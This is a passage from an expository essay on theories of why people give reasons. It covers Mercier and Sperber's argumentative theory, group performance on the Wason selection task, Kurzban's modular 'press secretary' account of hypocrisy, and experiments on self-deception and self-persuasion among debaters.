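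Both gain from this exchange. Martin convinces Sarah when trust alone would not have been enough, and Sarah accepts good advice she would otherwise have rejected.

### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

Someone who wants to persuade has little use for arguments that favor the other side. Mercier and Sperber therefore predict a myside bias, the tendency to look for arguments for one's own view and to judge them leniently. (Their 2011 paper uses the more common name, confirmation bias.) They also predict that a person who rejects a claim will look just as eagerly for evidence against it, so the bias is not a general preference for confirming claims.

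Mercier adds that speakers should be lazy about anticipating objections. Suppose Martin and Sarah are choosing between two apartments, and he argues for the one in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. She replies that it would lengthen hers. He then points out that she goes to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. He could have prepared for her objection, but she might have raised a dozen others, so it was easier to wait for her reply.

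Listeners should instead be demanding, because they lose if a bad argument persuades them. But they also lose if they reject a good one, so they should recognize its strength even when they dislike the conclusion.

Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment by Koriat and colleagues as evidence of myside bias. Participants answered general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Those who had to give reasons for their answers were as overconfident as those who gave no reasons, which suggests that people think of supporting reasons without prompting. Those who had to give reasons against their answers were much less overconfident.

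People also test other people's ideas harder than their own. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule and try to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers in ascending order" will usually try 8, 10, 12. Mercier and Sperber do not count this as bias, because it is normally sensible for people to look for something where they expect to find it, such as keys in the pocket where they remember putting them. They find it more telling that fewer than one in ten participants tried to disprove their own hypotheses even when experimenters told them to. More participants did so when they thought the hypothesis was someone else's.

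People are good at finding counterexamples to conclusions they don't believe, such as "All fish are trout", and they spend no longer on these problems than on those with believable conclusions. This is hard to explain if myside bias comes from having too little working memory to consider alternatives, which is a common explanation, though it fits any theory in which people look for what they want to find.

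As evidence of how listeners evaluate arguments, Mercier and Sperber cite a 1979 study by Petty and Cacioppo in which students heard arguments for a compulsory final-year exam. The strong arguments included data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had taken such an exam. One weak argument quoted a graduate student who thought undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students had to. Students who would have had to take the exam themselves found the strong arguments much more persuasive than the weak ones.

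### Four cards, alone and in groups

The best-known test of these ideas is another of Wason's problems, the selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

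| Card | What the hidden side could show | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| E | An odd number would break the rule | Yes |
| K | The rule makes no claim about consonants | No |
| 4 | A vowel fits the rule, and the rule also allows a consonant | No |
| 7 | A vowel would break the rule | Yes |

Only about 10 percent of people working alone choose E and 7. The usual mistake is to choose the 4, which can fit the rule but cannot break it. People still choose E and 4 when the rule says that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number on the other side, which makes E and 4 the correct answer. A preference for confirming evidence therefore does not explain the choice. Mercier and Sperber infer that people intuitively pick the cards that the rule mentions, and that the bias comes afterward, when people use reasoning to justify their choice instead of checking it.

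People do better when they want the rule to be false. In an experiment by Dawson and colleagues, the rule attributed a stereotype to everyone in a group. More than half of participants chose the right cards when the stereotype was negative and about their own group, compared with fewer than 20 percent in every other condition. Many people who fail the standard task therefore seem able to solve it but have no motive to look for a counterexample.

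In a discussion, each person is motivated to find what is wrong with the others' answers. Mercier and Sperber report that groups reached 80 percent correct in a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil. One member knowing the answer and telling the rest cannot account for the whole gain. If one person in ten can solve the task alone, a group of five chosen at random has only a 41 percent chance of including someone who can (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). Some groups must therefore have found an answer that none of their members would have found alone. Mercier and Sperber explain that several people may each be partly right, and discussion lets the group keep the correct parts.

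They also reject the idea that groups simply defer to their cleverest member. In transcripts, most participants changed their minds only when someone had thoroughly convinced them they were wrong. Greater effort is also an unlikely explanation, because groups usually achieve less than their members could, and paying people to get the right answer does little to improve reasoning.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier concluded in 2014 that arguments explain the success of groups better than a tendency to follow whoever sounds most certain. In the kind of problem they used, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Mercier reports that people's confidence in the wrong answer did not affect how likely they were to change their minds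 after reading an argument for the right one. In group discussions, a single member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others.

Mercier lists similar gains among French and Japanese students, adults in a traditional Maya community, and children as young as five. Groups also do better than individuals at detecting lies, forecasting political events and making medical diagnoses, although the gains are smaller. In these tasks nobody can prove the answer on the spot, so even a sound argument may not settle the question.

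People do not always accept an answer that can be proved correct. Macchi and Bagassi gave participants a problem in which a man buys and sells the same horse twice, making a profit each time. His total profit is the sum of the two, but he pays more to buy the horse back than he had sold it for, and many people wrongly subtract the difference as a loss. Seeing the correct calculation did not change their minds unless it came with an explanation of their particular mistake. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, answered that the experiment involved no group discussion, and that these participants had already done the correct calculation as part of their own, so seeing it gave them no reason to drop the extra subtraction. Both points are fair. Mercier and Sperber accepted that their theory would be in trouble if arguments for the right answer failed more often than they succeeded.

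When the members of a group already agree, discussion should make their views more extreme. Each member can offer arguments for the shared view, and nobody has a motive to find fault with them, so everyone comes away with more reasons for the same opinion. Psychologists have often observed this effect, which they call group polarization. Mercier and Sperber add that discussion among people who disagree often brings their views closer together.

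One apparent exception is a group of twelve men, most of them Quakers, who helped lead the British campaign against the slave trade. They all opposed slavery, so discussion might have pushed them to demand the immediate freeing of all slaves, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead, they chose the more achievable aim of ending the trade. Mercier and Sperber suggest that the men still had something to argue about because they shared an ultimate goal but disagreed about how to reach it. That is plausible, but almost any group disagrees about something. Unless researchers identify the disagreement before the discussion begins, they can explain any outcome, good or bad, by pointing afterward to what the group agreed or disagreed about.

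### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Most of this evidence compares arguments that people produce with different arguments that they hear. A fairer test would have people judge the same argument both as their own and as someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues did this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using a version of the choice blindness trick used with the photographs of faces.

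In one experiment, 237 people answered five logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument attributed to another participant, and could change their own answer. On the fourth problem, the argument was actually their own, and the screen misreported their earlier answer. It showed the correct answer as theirs if they had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if they had been right.

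In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. On the problem the researchers later manipulated, participants abandoned 13 percent of their correct answers and 17 percent of their incorrect ones, so looking for reasons did not help them tell the two apart. They were more critical of their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them.

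| Participants who did not notice the trick | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

The overall rejection rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants who rejected the argument kept the answer they believed they had given, so someone who never changes an answer would have appeared highly critical. The difference between the last two rows is more informative, because stubbornness alone would not make people reject more of the bad arguments than the good ones. But participants who had originally been wrong were now shown the correct answer as their own, and some may have recognized it as right without finding any flaw in the argument against it.

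The results also leave out about half of the participants, who said afterward that they had noticed the trick. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a report on the study, noted that these people tended to do well on the problems. The rest may have paid less attention to the problems and to their own answers. That would explain why they gave careless arguments and then failed to recognize them, but not why they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they thought someone else had written them. The safest conclusion is that people who argue carelessly can judge their own arguments more carefully when they think the arguments are someone else's. The experiments don't show how far this applies to people who argue well.

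### Decisions that are easy to justify

People can also prepare arguments before anyone challenges them. Mercier and Sperber therefore predict that a person with no strong preference who expects to have to defend her choice will pick the option that is easiest to defend, even if another would suit her better.

In a 1989 experiment by Simonson, people chose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. Some were also offered a third beer, which cost more than the better one but was no better. Adding the third beer led more people to choose the better one, even though hardly anyone has a reason to buy the third and its presence should make no difference. People who chose the better beer could now say that it was as good as another beer and cost less. The effect was stronger when participants had to justify their choices, and those who relied on such reasons made choices that fitted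 their own stated preferences less well.

The need for a reason can also stop people from doing something they would do whichever way an uncertain event turned out. Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine that they had just played a game with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them a second round. Most people who imagined winning the first round accepted, because they could afford to lose. Most people who imagined losing also accepted, because they wanted to recover their money. But most people who did not know the result refused. Either result would have given them a reason to play, but the two reasons contradict each other, so they had no single reason to give.

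In another study, people chose between a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach, worth two dollars, and a small heart-shaped one worth 50 cents. Sixty-eight percent chose the cockroach, although 54 percent thought they would enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber call this the wrong choice, made because size and price are easier to defend than a feeling of disgust. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran replied in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin* that if early humans had faced such a choice, the ones who reasoned their way to more food would have done better. Whether reasoning led people to the wrong choice depends on whether the aim was to enjoy the chocolate or to get the most food.

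Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning usually leads to good decisions, because good decisions tend to be easier to justify. The exceptions matter to them because those are the only cases in which a justifiable choice differs from a good one. Their later *Replies to Critics* proposes ways to check whether an error comes from a search for justifications. If it does, the error should become more common when people must account for their choices and less common when a distracting task leaves them little attention for reasoning. Other animals should not make it at all.

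### Justification and the two systems

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber added self-justification to argument as a function of reasoning. People justify themselves so that others will think well of them and know what to expect of them. In *Replies to Critics*, they explain that the same reason can serve both functions. For example, a doctor who tells a colleague that she stopped a drug because it was damaging the patient's liver is defending her decision. If she tells him this while he is deciding whether to prescribe the drug, she is giving him an argument against it.

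Mercier and Sperber also claim that the reasons people give for a conclusion generally played no part in leading them to it. This does not fit easily with their own account of decisions, since the people who chose a beer because they could defend the choice did act on the reason they found. Perhaps people who start with a strong intuition usually find reasons only after reaching their conclusion, but reasons can determine the choice when people have no strong intuition.

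A 2008 experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno shows why self-justification may be morally harmful. Participants could take a short, enjoyable task and leave a stranger with a long, hard one, or let a computer assign the tasks at random. Those who took the easy task rated their own behavior as fairer than people left with the hard task rated the same behavior in others. The difference disappeared when both groups had to judge while doing a second task that left them little capacity to reason. In 2011, Mercier and Sperber used this result to argue that people need reasoning to excuse what would otherwise feel unfair to them.

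In the book, Mercier and Sperber also gave up the contrast between two mental systems. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and can correct System 1's mistakes. In 2011, Mercier and Sperber still called their theory a "dual-process approach", although they already held that reasoning uses intuitions about reasons. By 2019, they wrote that they did not accept the distinction. In their view, reasoning is one kind of intuitive inference among many and does not supervise the others. This makes its failure to correct a first answer less surprising, since it did not evolve mainly for that purpose.

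In *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, the linguist Salvador Mascarenhas (2019) largely agreed with the book's account of deliberate reasoning. But he thought Mercier and Sperber had treated a whole field unfairly, because many of the theories they attacked were mainly meant to explain quick, intuitive inferences. They answered that the book disputed a narrower claim, that System 2 exists mainly to correct such inferences. Daniel Kahneman, Keith Stanovich and Jonathan Evans had all written this at times.

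### Objections and replies

If reasoning evolved to persuade others, it is odd that arguments ever change people's minds. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran thought that a tool for persuasion should make people in a debate defend their views with increasing skill, whereas groups are good at finding the truth. They proposed an alternative based on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's ideas, in which a person learns to reason by turning conversation with others into conversation with herself. Reasoning would then take the form of a debate but serve to help the individual form new beliefs.

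Mercier's account of listeners answers part of this objection. If listeners could not tell good arguments from bad, they would do better to ignore all arguments, and speakers would have no reason to offer any. But listeners benefit only if speakers sometimes have something true and useful to tell them. Mercier accepts that discussion works only when people share some interest, even if it is just an interest in having accurate beliefs. In a dispute over an inheritance, for example, each side may gain more by refusing to see the other's point. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran also admitted a weakness in their own theory, which gives a solitary thinker no good reason to favor evidence for what she already believes.

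Some people reason well alone, including the 10 percent who solve the card problem without help. Mercier and Sperber suggest that these people have learned to distance themselves from their own opinions, perhaps by anticipating what critics would say. They call this an acquired skill that goes against a natural tendency. In *The Function of Reason*, Sperber responds to examples of great solitary thinkers by saying that their achievements are the work of many minds exploring different directions. He says that some people were luckier than others in what they hit on, and then used reason to defend it. Luck and collaboration surely matter, but a mathematician who spots an error in her own proof before showing it to anyone has used reasoning to correct herself. The theory allows for this but does less to explain how she does it.

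Listeners often seem as biased as speakers. In the death penalty study that Haidt cited, people criticized research that had used almost the same methods as research they accepted. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had opinions to defend, so they mostly produced arguments against the research when they were supposed to be evaluating it. Mercier adds that people who only read an argument cannot get answers to their objections, which may be why discussion with experts increases support for flu vaccination while written messages do little.

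This reply risks protecting the theory from any evidence of bias, because researchers could describe every unfair evaluation as the production of counterarguments. To test the reply, researchers would have to measure how strong people find an argument before they look for counterarguments. In 2016, Mercier listed as an open question whether this first evaluation is biased. In 2019, Mercier and Sperber reported preliminary results in which people rated equally strong arguments much the same whether the source was trusted or distrusted. These results are some evidence against a bias toward trusted sources, but they do not rule out a bias toward welcome conclusions.

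Maralee Harrell, a philosopher who studies the teaching of argument, disputed the claim that people are skilled arguers. She found that untrained college students could usually identify the conclusion of a simple argument, but were poor at identifying its premises and how they supported it. She attributed improvement in these skills to specific training. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which even two-year-olds responded differently to strong and weak arguments. They admit that the children may have treated a premise as more information rather than as a reason for the conclusion. Harrell's students may have understood the arguments without being able to identify their parts, as native speakers can use a sentence without being able to analyze its grammar.

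People could reason as Mercier and Sperber describe even if reasoning did not evolve for argument. In *The Argumentative Theory*, an essay for the website Edge, Mercier (2011) defended inferring function from performance with the example of a hammer. Anyone who thinks a hammer is for driving screws can try it and find that it works badly. Such a test can rule out a proposed function, but it is less helpful when several proposals fit. A hammer would also make a good paperweight, and we know that this isn't its function because we know why people make hammers. We have no comparable record of how reasoning evolved. Mercier and Sperber acknowledged in 2011 that other theories could yield most of the same predictions, but claimed that theirs explained the findings in a more principled way.

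Mercier and Sperber later wrote that their theory would be undermined by evidence of a deep bias against reasons that challenge one's own view, or by evidence that another function explains the pattern better. They also hold that myside bias occurs only in reasoning, not in perception, memory or other kinds of thinking. If psychologists found it throughout the mind, it would no longer be evidence that reasoning in particular evolved for argument.

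## The modular mind and its press secretary

Mercier and Sperber think people give reasons mainly to convince others. The psychologist Robert Kurzban thinks much of what people say about themselves is meant to make others think well of them, and that this can work better when the speakers don't know the whole truth about themselves. He set out the idea with Athena Aktipis in a 2007 article, "Modularity and the Social Mind", and then in a popular book, *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). Both works treat the mind as a collection of separate mechanisms, which is more controversial than the claim about reputation.

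### Separate mechanisms

A module is a specialized mental mechanism with its own inputs and limited access to the information in other mechanisms. The standard example comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. In a talk reported by Zócalo Public Square, Kurzban asked his audience to imagine drawing the lines themselves. They would know the lines were equal, but one would still look longer because the mechanism that estimates length does not use that knowledge.

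Kurzban believes the whole mind works this way, a view philosophers call massive modularity. He compares the mind to a smartphone, which has separate programs for weather, news and location. A phone can show the forecast for Boston while its map shows that the owner is in Chicago, and neither program is faulty. Similarly, two modules can hold contradictory information, and both can continue to affect what the person does.

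Some modules produce what a person says about herself. Kurzban compares them to a press secretary, who speaks for a government without making its decisions or knowing all the reasons for them. Kurzban and Aktipis (2007) argued that these modules serve to influence what other people believe about a person's traits, abilities and prospects. To do this, the statements they produce must be plausible, but they need not be accurate or consistent with information in other modules. In *And a Machiavellian Spin Doctor Shall Lead Them from the Spotlight*, a review of Kurzban's book, Mather and Hurst (2010) explain that a good image is useful because people are more willing to help someone who seems likely to return the favor.

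The press secretary differs from Gazzaniga's "interpreter", whose function is to look for order in events. The split-brain patient's remark about the chicken shed supports Kurzban's claim that people can talk about their actions without access to the causes. It doesn't support his claim that such talk serves the speaker's reputation, because the remark did not help the patient's reputation.

### Why it might help not to know

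A press secretary who has never heard of a scandal can deny it sincerely. Kurzban illustrated this in his talk with a line from the television series *The West Wing*, in which a press secretary says that she works best when she knows less than anyone else in the room. Similarly, a manager who never asks how her best salesman wins his contracts can praise his honesty without lying. If it turns out that he pays bribes, her colleagues will probably blame her less than if she had known. Kurzban thinks that information about a motive can likewise guide a person's behavior without reaching the modules that produce the person's account of it. Mather and Hurst report that he calls this strategic ignorance.

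It is easy to show that people don't know what influenced them, but harder to show that their ignorance is strategic. In his talk, Kurzban cited the shoppers who chose among identical stockings, and said that one part of the mind had chosen and another had to justify the choice. But the shoppers had nothing to gain from failing to notice that the stockings' position had influenced them. If ignorance protects a person's image, people should be worse at reporting embarrassing causes than harmless ones, and the stockings experiment did not compare the two.

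Mather and Hurst suggest another case, from a 1974 experiment by Dutton and Aron. Men who had just crossed a frightening bridge seemed to mistake the effects of fear for attraction to a woman they met there. Mather and Hurst propose that the mistake was useful, because a man who thinks he is attracted to a woman may approach her and eventually have children with her. They may be right, but Nisbett and Wilson's theory offers a simpler explanation. It requires only a plausible cause for a pounding heart, and an attractive woman is one.

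People also sometimes avoid information deliberately, for example by refusing tests for serious diseases. The economists who studied this behavior connected it with a wish to avoid anxiety, which would give people a reason to refuse the test even if nobody else ever learned the result. The refusal may therefore not be strategic ignorance, although it looks like it.

### From separate mechanisms to hypocrisy

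Suppose a town councilor calls for harsher penalties for drug users and takes cocaine on weekends. One mechanism in his mind produces disapproval when he hears that someone is using drugs, and another responds to the prospect of pleasure and makes him want cocaine when a friend offers it. Because the second works independently of the first, he can disapprove of drugs and take them anyway. If a colleague finds out and asks him to defend this, a third mechanism produces an explanation, perhaps that he works eighty hours a week and can stop whenever he likes. This mechanism needs information about what the colleague might accept, but not about why he took the drug.

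On this account, no single part of the councilor's mind has to believe both that drug use is wrong and that his own is acceptable. The contradiction becomes visible when someone compares what he says with what he does. Mather and Hurst quote Kurzban's conclusion that "the modular design of the human mind guarantees hypocrisy".

Separate mechanisms make this kind of contradiction possible but don't guarantee it, since the councilor could notice it and give up either the cocaine or the speeches. His behavior doesn't require separate mechanisms either. He might sincerely believe that all drug use is wrong, including his own, and give in to temptation. Hypocrites' tendency to judge themselves more leniently than they judge others does need a special explanation.

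Valdesolo and DeSteno found that people excused their own unfairness only when they had attention to spare for reasoning. This fits Kurzban's account, because they seem to have disapproved of their own behavior too until they could explain it away, but it fits Mercier and Sperber's account equally well.

### The patient who books a cruise

Kurzban also discusses a patient with a fatal illness who follows his doctor's advice but books a cruise for a date that his doctors don't expect him to live to see. Booking the cruise suggests that he doesn't believe he is dying, while following the advice suggests that he does. Kurzban argues that it is a mistake to look for one answer, because the patient doesn't have a single set of beliefs. One module holds the optimistic forecast, which shapes what he tells people and the plans he makes in front of them. Another holds something closer to the doctor's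 forecast, which guides how he looks after himself. The optimism may be useful even if it is false, because friends and colleagues have less reason to invest in someone who will soon die.

But the patient's behavior is also consistent with a single belief. If he thinks he has a one in ten chance of recovering, he may reasonably book a cruise he can cancel and follow medical advice that might improve his chances. Even a patient certain he would recover might follow the advice because he thought it would cure him. The case for conflicting beliefs would be stronger if the patient refused to pay extra for a refundable ticket while also giving away the clothes he would need on the ship, because no single estimate of his chances would explain both choices.

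### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers had proposed a related theory in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He suggested that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, gave several reasons why this might work. People who believe what they are saying avoid the mental effort of keeping up a lie and the signs that may give a conscious liar away. If others discover the truth, they may punish an honest mistake less than a lie. People who overrate themselves can also show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social advantages.

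The theory faces an old philosophical problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception*, philosophers have traditionally modeled self-deception on one person's deception of another. A deceiver knows the truth and gets someone else to believe the opposite. If the deceiver and the deceived are the same person, she must know the truth in order to hide it and not know it in order to be fooled. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that mental processes can be dissociated. For example, a person may have an unconscious memory that conflicts with her conscious one.

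Kurzban replied in a commentary titled "Two Problems with 'Self-Deception': No 'Self' and No 'Deception'". He agreed that being wrong can help in dealing with other people, but he doubted that there is a self to be deceived. If a patient's speech draws on an optimistic forecast while his medical decisions draw on an accurate one, two modules hold different information and no one has fooled him. Mercier similarly said in Scientific American's *Living a Lie* that it is misleading to describe one part of a person as deliberately fooling another part that is the "self".

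The disagreement is partly about words, because von Hippel and Trivers also divide the mind into processes that can conflict. But the two accounts suggest different consequences. A man who really convinces himself that he is a strong swimmer may drown, but if the belief is confined to the modules that produce his boasts, he can boast at dinner and still stay out of deep water. A third possibility is that he avoids evidence that he swims badly and so never learns the truth. This explanation requires neither a deceived self nor a hidden store of accurate information.

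### Learning just enough about Mark

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, tested the theory with an experiment on how people gather evidence. They asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark and offered a bonus that depended on how persuasive it was. Some had to present him as likable, others as unlikable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they formed. Before writing, participants watched short videos of Mark and could stop at any break. For some, the early videos mostly showed him behaving well, for instance by returning a wallet, and the later ones showed him catcalling or punching a friend. Others saw the bad behavior first.

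Participants who had to make Mark seem likable stopped watching sooner if the favorable videos came first. They came to think better of him themselves, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. Participants who had to make him seem unlikable showed the opposite pattern.

The experimenters assigned the goals and the order of the videos but not people's opinions of Mark, so they could not separate the effect of believing in him from the effect of having seen mostly favorable videos. Someone who has seen Mark return a wallet but never punch anyone has better material for a favorable speech, whatever she believes. The experiment also doesn't specifically support the existence of modules. A participant who stops before the unfavorable videos has no accurate opinion of Mark stored in another part of her mind. She used motivated reasoning to decide what to watch, and her opinion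 follows from what she saw.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) provides better evidence that belief itself helps people persuade others. In two experiments, 688 people took an intelligence test. Those who knew they could later earn money by persuading others that they had done well were more confident that they had, by about 6 percentage points (0.31 standard deviations). The researchers paid participants to report their real beliefs, so the extra confidence was probably sincere. They also manipulated participants' confidence and found that higher confidence made people more persuasive. In *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020), they wrote that confidence worked through both what people said and how they behaved while saying it.

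### Debaters who did not choose their side

In everyday life, it is hard to tell whether arguing for a position makes people believe it, because they usually argue for what they already believe. Debating competitions remove this difficulty by assigning sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters argued about 19 proposals, such as breaking up large technology companies. They had 15 minutes to prepare, without research. They answered one survey just before the hour-long debate and another just after.

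The surveys asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. For example, one statement in a debate on free movement within the European Union was that more than 35 percent of British respondents in a 2018 poll thought Europe's passport-free zone did Britain more harm than good, which would help the critics if true. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, which measured their faith in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic.

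For the first two measures, the researchers rewarded accuracy with a chance of a prize. If a debater reported a probability *r* (from 0 to 1), her chance of winning was 1 − (*R* − *r*)², where *R* was 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Under this rule, a debater maximizes her chance of winning by reporting the probability she believes. Someone who thinks a statement is 70 percent likely to be true and says so has a 79 percent chance of winning (0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51). If she reports 90 percent instead, her chance falls to 75 percent (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19).

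Before the organizers assigned sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they had moved apart.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful statements (points out of 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side's case (points out of 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Money for a helpful charity (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

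The charity gap before the debate was too small to distinguish from zero. The rise in confidence is smaller than it looks, because the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online tournaments, where the gap before the debate was already 6.9 points. They found no clear sign that an hour of argument had moved the sides closer together or further apart.

The first two gaps before the debate were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average across all three measures was 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. Publication bias and researchers' tendency to choose divisive topics may exaggerate the effect in those studies. In one of them, by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit. They disagreed much more about a fair settlement if they learned which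 side they were on before reading the evidence. The effects on their judgments were 1.09 and 0.93 standard deviations, but a later replication found 0.65 and 0.39.

The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among more experienced debaters, at about 4 points compared with about 10 for the less experienced, but the gap in confidence was much the same for both. The judges at the online tournaments, who were experienced debaters themselves, expected the effect and predicted its size quite well. So people can know that advocacy changes beliefs and still seem unable to prevent it.

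The debaters did listen to one another. At the online tournaments, they could list 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 afterward. Factual disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also fell, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Many of them were arguing against their own politics, so the debate gave them little reason to defend their party's view of the facts. They did have a reason to defend their assigned side, and disagreement between the assigned sides persisted. At the online tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80 percent as large the next day.

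### What the debates reveal about modules

If the debaters had privately kept an accurate view of the facts and were only talking like advocates, larger rewards should have brought it out. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from 5 euros to 50 for some questions. The gap in factual beliefs did not shrink. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but this could have been chance. The larger prize was also a weaker incentive than it sounds, because being biased still cost a debater only about 2 euros on average.

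Kurzban could say that an accurate belief existed in another module and that the mechanisms that produced the survey answers had no access to it. To test this, researchers would need another behavior that revealed the accurate belief, as the patient's obedience to his doctor is supposed to do. The charity measure comes closest, since the debaters' donations hardly changed before the debate while their stated beliefs did. But the gap in donations was clearer at in-person tournaments, and the researchers suspect that online debaters rushed through this question, which was the last and most complicated. Donations also reflect values, so a debater could change her mind about a fact without wanting to support a different cause.

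Ordinary motivated reasoning explains at least part of the result. Before the debate, participants thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 percent of the effect on factual beliefs, 44 percent of the effect on confidence and 58 percent of the small effect on donations. A debater who spends 15 minutes collecting arguments for one side, and does not correct for this, will overrate that side.

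The researchers also say they cannot tell whether debaters convince themselves in order to be more persuasive or as a side effect of searching for arguments, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. Debaters whose original beliefs happened to fit their assigned side received slightly better scores from the judges, as Trivers's theory predicts, but the evidence was weak. *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, the title of a 2025 article by Zhang and Rand, sums up the general point that a person can come to believe her own arguments without having hidden anything from herself.

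### Is anyone in charge?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor helped make modules a respectable idea in psychology in the early 1980s, but he thought that they handled tasks such as perception and did not make up the whole mind. He reviewed Kurzban's book for the London Review of Books in 2011 and found its arguments unconvincing. His main objection concerned how people combine beliefs. A woman who believes that her bank closes at five and that it is now a quarter past will quickly conclude that the bank is closed. Fodor argued that something in her mind must have access to both beliefs, and that people act successfully because they combine beliefs so reliably. He called the part that does this the executive and identified it with the self.

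Fodor also criticized Kurzban's argument that modules explain why preferences depend on context. Someone may like coffee but not while drinking tea, and like wine but not at breakfast. Kurzban thought it awkward to suppose that the mind consults an enormous list of such preferences. Fodor replied that if every item had its own module, the list of modules would be no shorter. This objection works against a theory with a coffee module and a wine module, but a single module for choosing food and drink could take account of many circumstances.

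In the book, Kurzban had already answered the demand for an executive. He quoted Fodor's earlier remark that if a community of computers lived in his head, somebody had better be in charge, "and, by God, it had better be me". Kurzban said he didn't know what Fodor meant by "somebody", "in charge" or "me". He guessed that the conscious modules do relatively little of the mind's work, and that they often lack information about how the person reached a decision.

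This doesn't explain how the woman worked out that the bank was closed. Kurzban can say that one module specializes in combining information from others. But the more information such a module receives, the more contradictions it should be able to detect, and the harder it becomes to explain why the councilor never notices his own. Unless a modular theory specifies which information passes between modules, it can explain both consistency and hypocrisy after the fact.

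Others doubted that even perception meets Fodor's conditions. In "Is the Mind Really Modular?" (2006), the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that supposedly separate systems affect one another, since what people see can change what they hear. Charles Lindholm, in a letter responding to Fodor's review, pointed out that Melanesian people tested in 1898 were less likely than Europeans to be fooled by the Müller-Lyer illusion. Experience may therefore shape the mechanism behind the illusion, though knowing that the lines are equal doesn't make it go away.

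Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition*, replied that such critics were attacking Fodor's definition rather than the broader one that evolutionary psychologists use. Under the broader definition, a module is a mechanism specialized for a particular function, and it need not be cut off from the rest of the mind. This answers much of Prinz's criticism, but it weakens the explanation of hypocrisy. Specialized mechanisms can still share all their information, and Kurzban needs limits on that sharing to explain why the councilor's disapproval has no effect on his weekends.

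Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the long dispute over modularity confuses different levels of description. We can describe a person who has beliefs and makes decisions, or the mechanisms that make this possible. Fodor's question about who is in charge belongs to the first level, and Kurzban's modules belong to the second. If that is right, Kurzban's failure to find an "I" among the mechanisms does not show that there is none, because the "I" belongs to the description of the person.

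Kurzban's claim about reputation can be true whichever side of this dispute is right. It requires only that people often lack access to the causes of their behavior and that their explanations tend to make them look good. The experiments support the first point well, but they provide less evidence for the second because few of them compare flattering explanations with unflattering ones.

### Three accounts compared

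Haidt, Mercier and Sperber, and Kurzban all think people give reasons largely for the benefit of others. They disagree about what those reasons are supposed to achieve, so different evidence would prove each account wrong.

| | Haidt | Mercier and Sperber | Kurzban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the audience? | Friends and allies whose judgments the speaker wants to influence | Listeners who will not simply take the speaker's word, and people who may judge her conduct | Anyone whose good opinion may be useful to the speaker |
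| Does the speaker know the cause of her judgment or action? | Usually not, because intuitions arise without awareness of the steps | Usually not, because she finds the reason separately | Often not, and knowing may make her less convincing |
| Should good counterarguments move her? | Seldom, unless they trigger a new intuition | Yes, if they are strong enough and she evaluates them instead of defending her view | They may change what she says without changing what she does |
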